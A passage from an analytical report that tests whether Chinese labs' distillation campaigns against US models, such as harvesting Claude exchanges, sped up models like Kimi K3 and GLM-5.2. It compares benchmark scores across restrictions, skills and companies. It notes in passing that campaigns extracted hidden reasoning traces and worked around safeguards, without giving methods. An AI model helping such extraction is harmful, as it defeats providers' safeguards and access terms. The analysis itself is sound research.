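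This matters because the original R1 and V3 caused the alarm about cheap Chinese models. The only models on the list that could have contributed to those two are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, none of which reasons at length before answering. The list does not include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that people compared with R1. The agencies may have unpublished evidence about o1, but the list does not support the claim that the original R1 learned its long reasoning from an American model.

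The gains from the revisions to V3 and R1 also set an upper limit on how much the later teachers can have added by mid-2025. V3 gained 4.0 ECI points between December and March, and R1 gained 2.3 between January and May. Those gains include the effects of everything else DeepSeek changed, such as any use of R1's outputs to improve V3.

### Comparing progress before and after a restriction

When a provider hides its reasoning traces or bans a company's accounts, the company's progress should slow within a few months if it depended on the data it lost. Anthropic returned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning but switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. The best new Chinese model trailed the first US model ranked above it by 5.3 months in May (the new version of R1), 6.7 months in November (Kimi K2 Thinking) and 7.5 months in December (DeepSeek-V3.2).

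That is the predicted direction, but the lag had already grown from 1.1 to 5.3 months before the change could have had any effect. By July 2026 the lag had fallen to 4.4 months, even though Claude still hid its full reasoning. Campaigns had found ways to extract hidden traces, so the restriction probably weakened over time.

Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026 is a poor dividing line because it didn't end the collection. Anthropic later counted far more traffic from Moonshot and DeepSeek than it had in February. MiniMax had made the most exchanges of the three companies, 13 million, yet its ECI score rose only from 146.8 for M2.5 in February to 147.8 for M3 in June. The scores fit two explanations equally well. Losing access to Claude may have stalled MiniMax's progress, or the exchanges may never have helped it much.

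A company can also stockpile answers or switch to another teacher model, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards hindered it. In either case, a ban by one provider would have little effect on the company's next model, even if distillation were essential.

### Comparing copied skills with other skills

If a campaign helps mainly with the skills it targets, the student model should be closest to the leaders in those skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to fit this pattern. Anthropic had said that Moonshot was targeting coding and agentic skills. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 1,679 to Fable's 1,631 in a ranking of front-end coding by human voters, but solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%.

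However, the agencies also list mathematics among Moonshot's targets, and Moonshot must have added something of its own to overtake Fable in front-end work. Developers try to copy the skills that customers pay for, and they work hardest on those same skills themselves, so a model would be strongest in the targeted areas even without distillation.

K3 did worse in cyber security. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, where a model receives a known vulnerability and has to build a working attack. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. Safeguards on American models may well limit how much a campaign can collect about hacking, but K3 could also be weak there because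 Moonshot did less cyber training.

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show a different pattern, with software among its weaker areas. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 87.1%. The gap was smaller on science olympiad problems, at 74.5% to 79.5%, and the two models were level on GPQA Diamond. However, GPQA scores above 90% leave little room for a gap, and there is no detailed record of what Zhipu collected before June.

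### Comparing accused companies with others

If distillation speeds up a rival's AI, companies that collected a lot of data should improve faster than similar companies that did not. Epoch's scores allow a rough test. Anthropic's largest counts cover May to July 2026, so the table splits the record at the end of April. For each period, it compares each company's best model at the start with its best model at the end. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they have no stronger outside model to learn from.

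| Company | ECI gain, 31 Jul 2025 to 30 Apr 2026 | ECI gain, 30 Apr to 13 Aug 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic reported for summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 4.6 | 7.1 | 151 million |
| Moonshot | 10.4 | 6.3 | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 7.3 | 5.9 | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | – | 1.2 | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | – | 1.0 | no count |
| Google | 8.8 | 2.5 | not accused |
| xAI | 5.2 | 4.1 | not accused |
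| Meta | 19.5 | 2.6 | not accused |
| Mistral | 7.2 | 0.0 | not accused |

The three accused companies with scores for both periods went from gaining an average of 0.8 points a month to gaining 1.9. The four others slowed from 1.1 to 0.7. At face value, this supports the view that the campaigns worked.

The result is fragile, however, because it depends on releases by Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek between 16 July and 13 August. If the second period had ended on 30 June, those three companies would have averaged 0.7 points a month, slightly less than before, and the four others would have gained nothing. Mistral's zero reflects a release two days before the dividing line. Zhipu and MiniMax, which are missing from the average, improved little. The comparison group is also flawed, because Elon Musk has partly admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, and Meta and Google have much more compute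 than most of the accused companies.

The accused companies' gains in the second period also follow the order of Anthropic's counts, from Alibaba down to Zhipu. With four companies, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. But GLM-5.2, Zhipu's last model in these data, came out in mid-June, too early for much of that summer's traffic to have helped it. Alibaba is also by far the largest of the four and can afford more training as well as more queries.

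The February counts put MiniMax well ahead of Moonshot, with DeepSeek last, but the labs' gains were in almost the reverse order. From their best models in February to their best in mid-August, Moonshot gained 9.1 points, DeepSeek 8.7 and MiniMax 1.0. DeepSeek's later traffic could explain part of its gain, but the lab had only weeks to use the July data before its August release.
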